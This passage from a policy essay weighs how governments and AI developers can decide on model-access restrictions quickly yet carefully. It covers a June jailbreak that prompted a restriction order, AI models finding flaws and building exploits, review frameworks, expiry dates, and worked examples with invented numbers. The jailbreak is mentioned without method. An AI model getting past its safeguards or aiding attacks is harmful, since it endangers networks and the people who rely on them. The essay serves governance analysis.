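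This reply has some historical support. The National Academies' experts compare the present with the late 1990s, when organisations connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Better software practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance came only after major break-ins, and the weaknesses persisted in the meantime. The experts think AI is spreading faster than the internet did, and that society now has far more to lose.

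The experts also judge that AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them. An official who waits for a widely accepted test may therefore wait too long. But poor measurement is also a reason to distrust restrictions imposed with confidence. In June, the government and Anthropic had no accepted scale for judging how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. The experts made no formal recommendations, and their judgement supports better tests more clearly than it supports either acting quickly or waiting.

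Another part of the reply is that nobody should have needed more time to think. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He told Congress two days after the June order that recent models had followed a trend visible for years (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Early in 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a well-known programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. The record on finding flaws was similar:

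| When | What AI systems found |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | A flaw in the widely used database SQLite, which the system also patched |
| Spring 2025 | 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, in a study at Berkeley |
| Summer 2025 | About 20 flaws in open-source software, using Google's Big Sleep |

This evidence is good on programming and finding flaws, but weaker on building exploits, where Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Even that lead is a modest surprise for anyone who had followed the subject since 2024.

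The visible trend is a weak argument for haste, though, because if officials and companies could see these abilities coming, they could also have agreed in advance who would decide, on what evidence and with what right of reply. They had to improvise in June 2026 partly because they had not prepared in earlier years. Meserole drew the milder lesson that policymakers had been paying too little attention, and he wanted stronger channels for companies and government to share information.

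### When two weeks are worth paying for

As an example with invented numbers, suppose attackers will catch up in 26 weeks, and a company spends the first two asking outsiders who should get its new model. The consultation uses 2/26 of that time, or about 8%.

Suppose also that defenders with the model repair 25 flaws a week. If the company acts at once, they repair 650 before attackers catch up. If it waits two weeks and nobody repairs anything in the meantime, they repair 600. The consultation makes up for the delay if it raises the rate by about 8%, to just over 27 a week, perhaps by identifying hospital equipment suppliers the company had overlooked. If defenders can still repair 15 flaws a week with public models while they wait, an increase of about 3% is enough.

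Whether to consult before deciding on a restriction depends largely on how long a mistake would last. Suppose a quick decision has a one in five chance of being wrong, and consultation would catch half of such mistakes. Consultation then has a 10% chance of preventing a mistake. If each week of waiting normally means one week of lost defensive work, two weeks of consultation are worthwhile only if the mistake would do harm equal to more than 20 weeks of lost work, because 10% of 20 is 2.

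| Invented case | Cost of a mistake | Expected saving from consultation | Cost of waiting two weeks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A restriction that ends after 3 weeks | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | Act, then consult |
| A restriction that lasts 26 weeks | 26 | 2.6 | 2 | Consult first |
| The same restriction during a wave of attacks, when each week of waiting costs 6 | 26 | 2.6 | 12 | Act, then consult |
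| An open-weight release, counting only two years of its effects | 104 | 10.4 | 2 | Consult first |

Different assumptions would move the break-even point, but under any of them a quick decision is easier to justify when people can undo a mistake quickly or when attacks are already under way. The open-weight release is the clearest case for waiting, because it is permanent. A restriction is easier to reverse, though never completely, because lifting it won't undo the damage if an intruder breaks in while a defender is without its usual tool.

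By this reasoning, the speed of the June order is easier to defend than its breadth or its lack of an announced end date. The officials who issued it believed misuse was a serious and immediate risk, and they could restore access later, as they did. The April restriction is a harder case because Anthropic was already holding Mythos Preview back and had drafted its plan by late March, so it could have consulted more widely about partners while the first ones started work.

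The August framework provides for review of closed models but exempts open ones, and Axios reported that it explicitly avoids restricting open models after release. There are practical reasons for the exemption, since closed models have usually been the most capable and an American framework can't bind the Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models. But 30 days of review would be more useful for an American open-weight model than for a closed one of similar ability, because developers can withdraw only the closed one after release. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending review to such open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

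### Ways to act quickly and still deliberate

An expiry date would do the most to make quick decisions safer. In the invented example, it shortens a restriction from 26 weeks to three, so officials can act first without risking a long mistake. The government also has to make its case again if it wants the restriction to continue. Conner proposes a clearly temporary power of this kind for AI models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule the president. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include protections for free speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

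Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After brief extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and gave the other two new end dates. An expiry date forces people to decide again, but they may simply renew the measure, especially if they have learned nothing new about its effects. For AI models, the period before expiry should be much shorter than four years, since Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a classifier against the jailbreak that prompted the June order.

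Governments can publish their criteria even when they act quickly. CISA's patching directive, which sets out its criteria in full, came out in the same month as the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. For access to models, Hurel points to Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act, which let the EU's AI Office request information from developers, evaluate their models and appoint independent experts to help. Those powers are published, although Hurel notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to a regulator.

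Publishing criteria also lets people challenge them. Hurel asks whether a cyber review needs at least 30 days or whether that was just the period negotiators could agree on. Bargaining seems the more likely explanation, since earlier proposals ranged from 14 to 90 days. A published reason for choosing 30 days would let testers explain how long they actually need. Developers could try to design models around published rules, but the government can publish a test's rules and keep its questions secret.

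Britain has a good precedent for independent evaluation. In the spring, AISI published reports on how capable the models were and how far to trust the results, without explaining how to attack a network. In June, a similar report on Fable 5's safeguards could have given officials and Anthropic a shared set of facts. Such work takes time, so an emergency restriction might have to begin before the results arrive. Whether it continues could then depend on those results.

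Later review would be more useful if officials had to answer specific questions, such as whether attackers used another model instead and what work defenders had to postpone. OpenAI came close to this in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages and studied what happened after each one. But it was reviewing its own decision, and an outside reviewer would have been more convincing. No such review exists for the limits on GPT-5.6, even though they were brief and the developer kept records of who had access.

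Rules agreed before an emergency would save the most time, but they are hard to write well. The first time the High cybersecurity safeguards in OpenAI's safety framework applied, people disagreed about what the framework required. The scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic and other companies began drafting should be easier to apply because it is narrower. Hurel recognises that formal standards take longer to write than emergencies allow, so she suggests agreeing first on minimum disclosures and on what triggers a review. The essay in War on the Rocks goes further and proposes a standing body to review models.

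Such a body could settle in advance who may order a pause, how narrow the pause must be, how many hours the developer has to reply and when the order lapses. It could also hold practice exercises. One in the spring might have revealed, while no model was at stake, that nobody had agreed how to rate a jailbreak and that Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.
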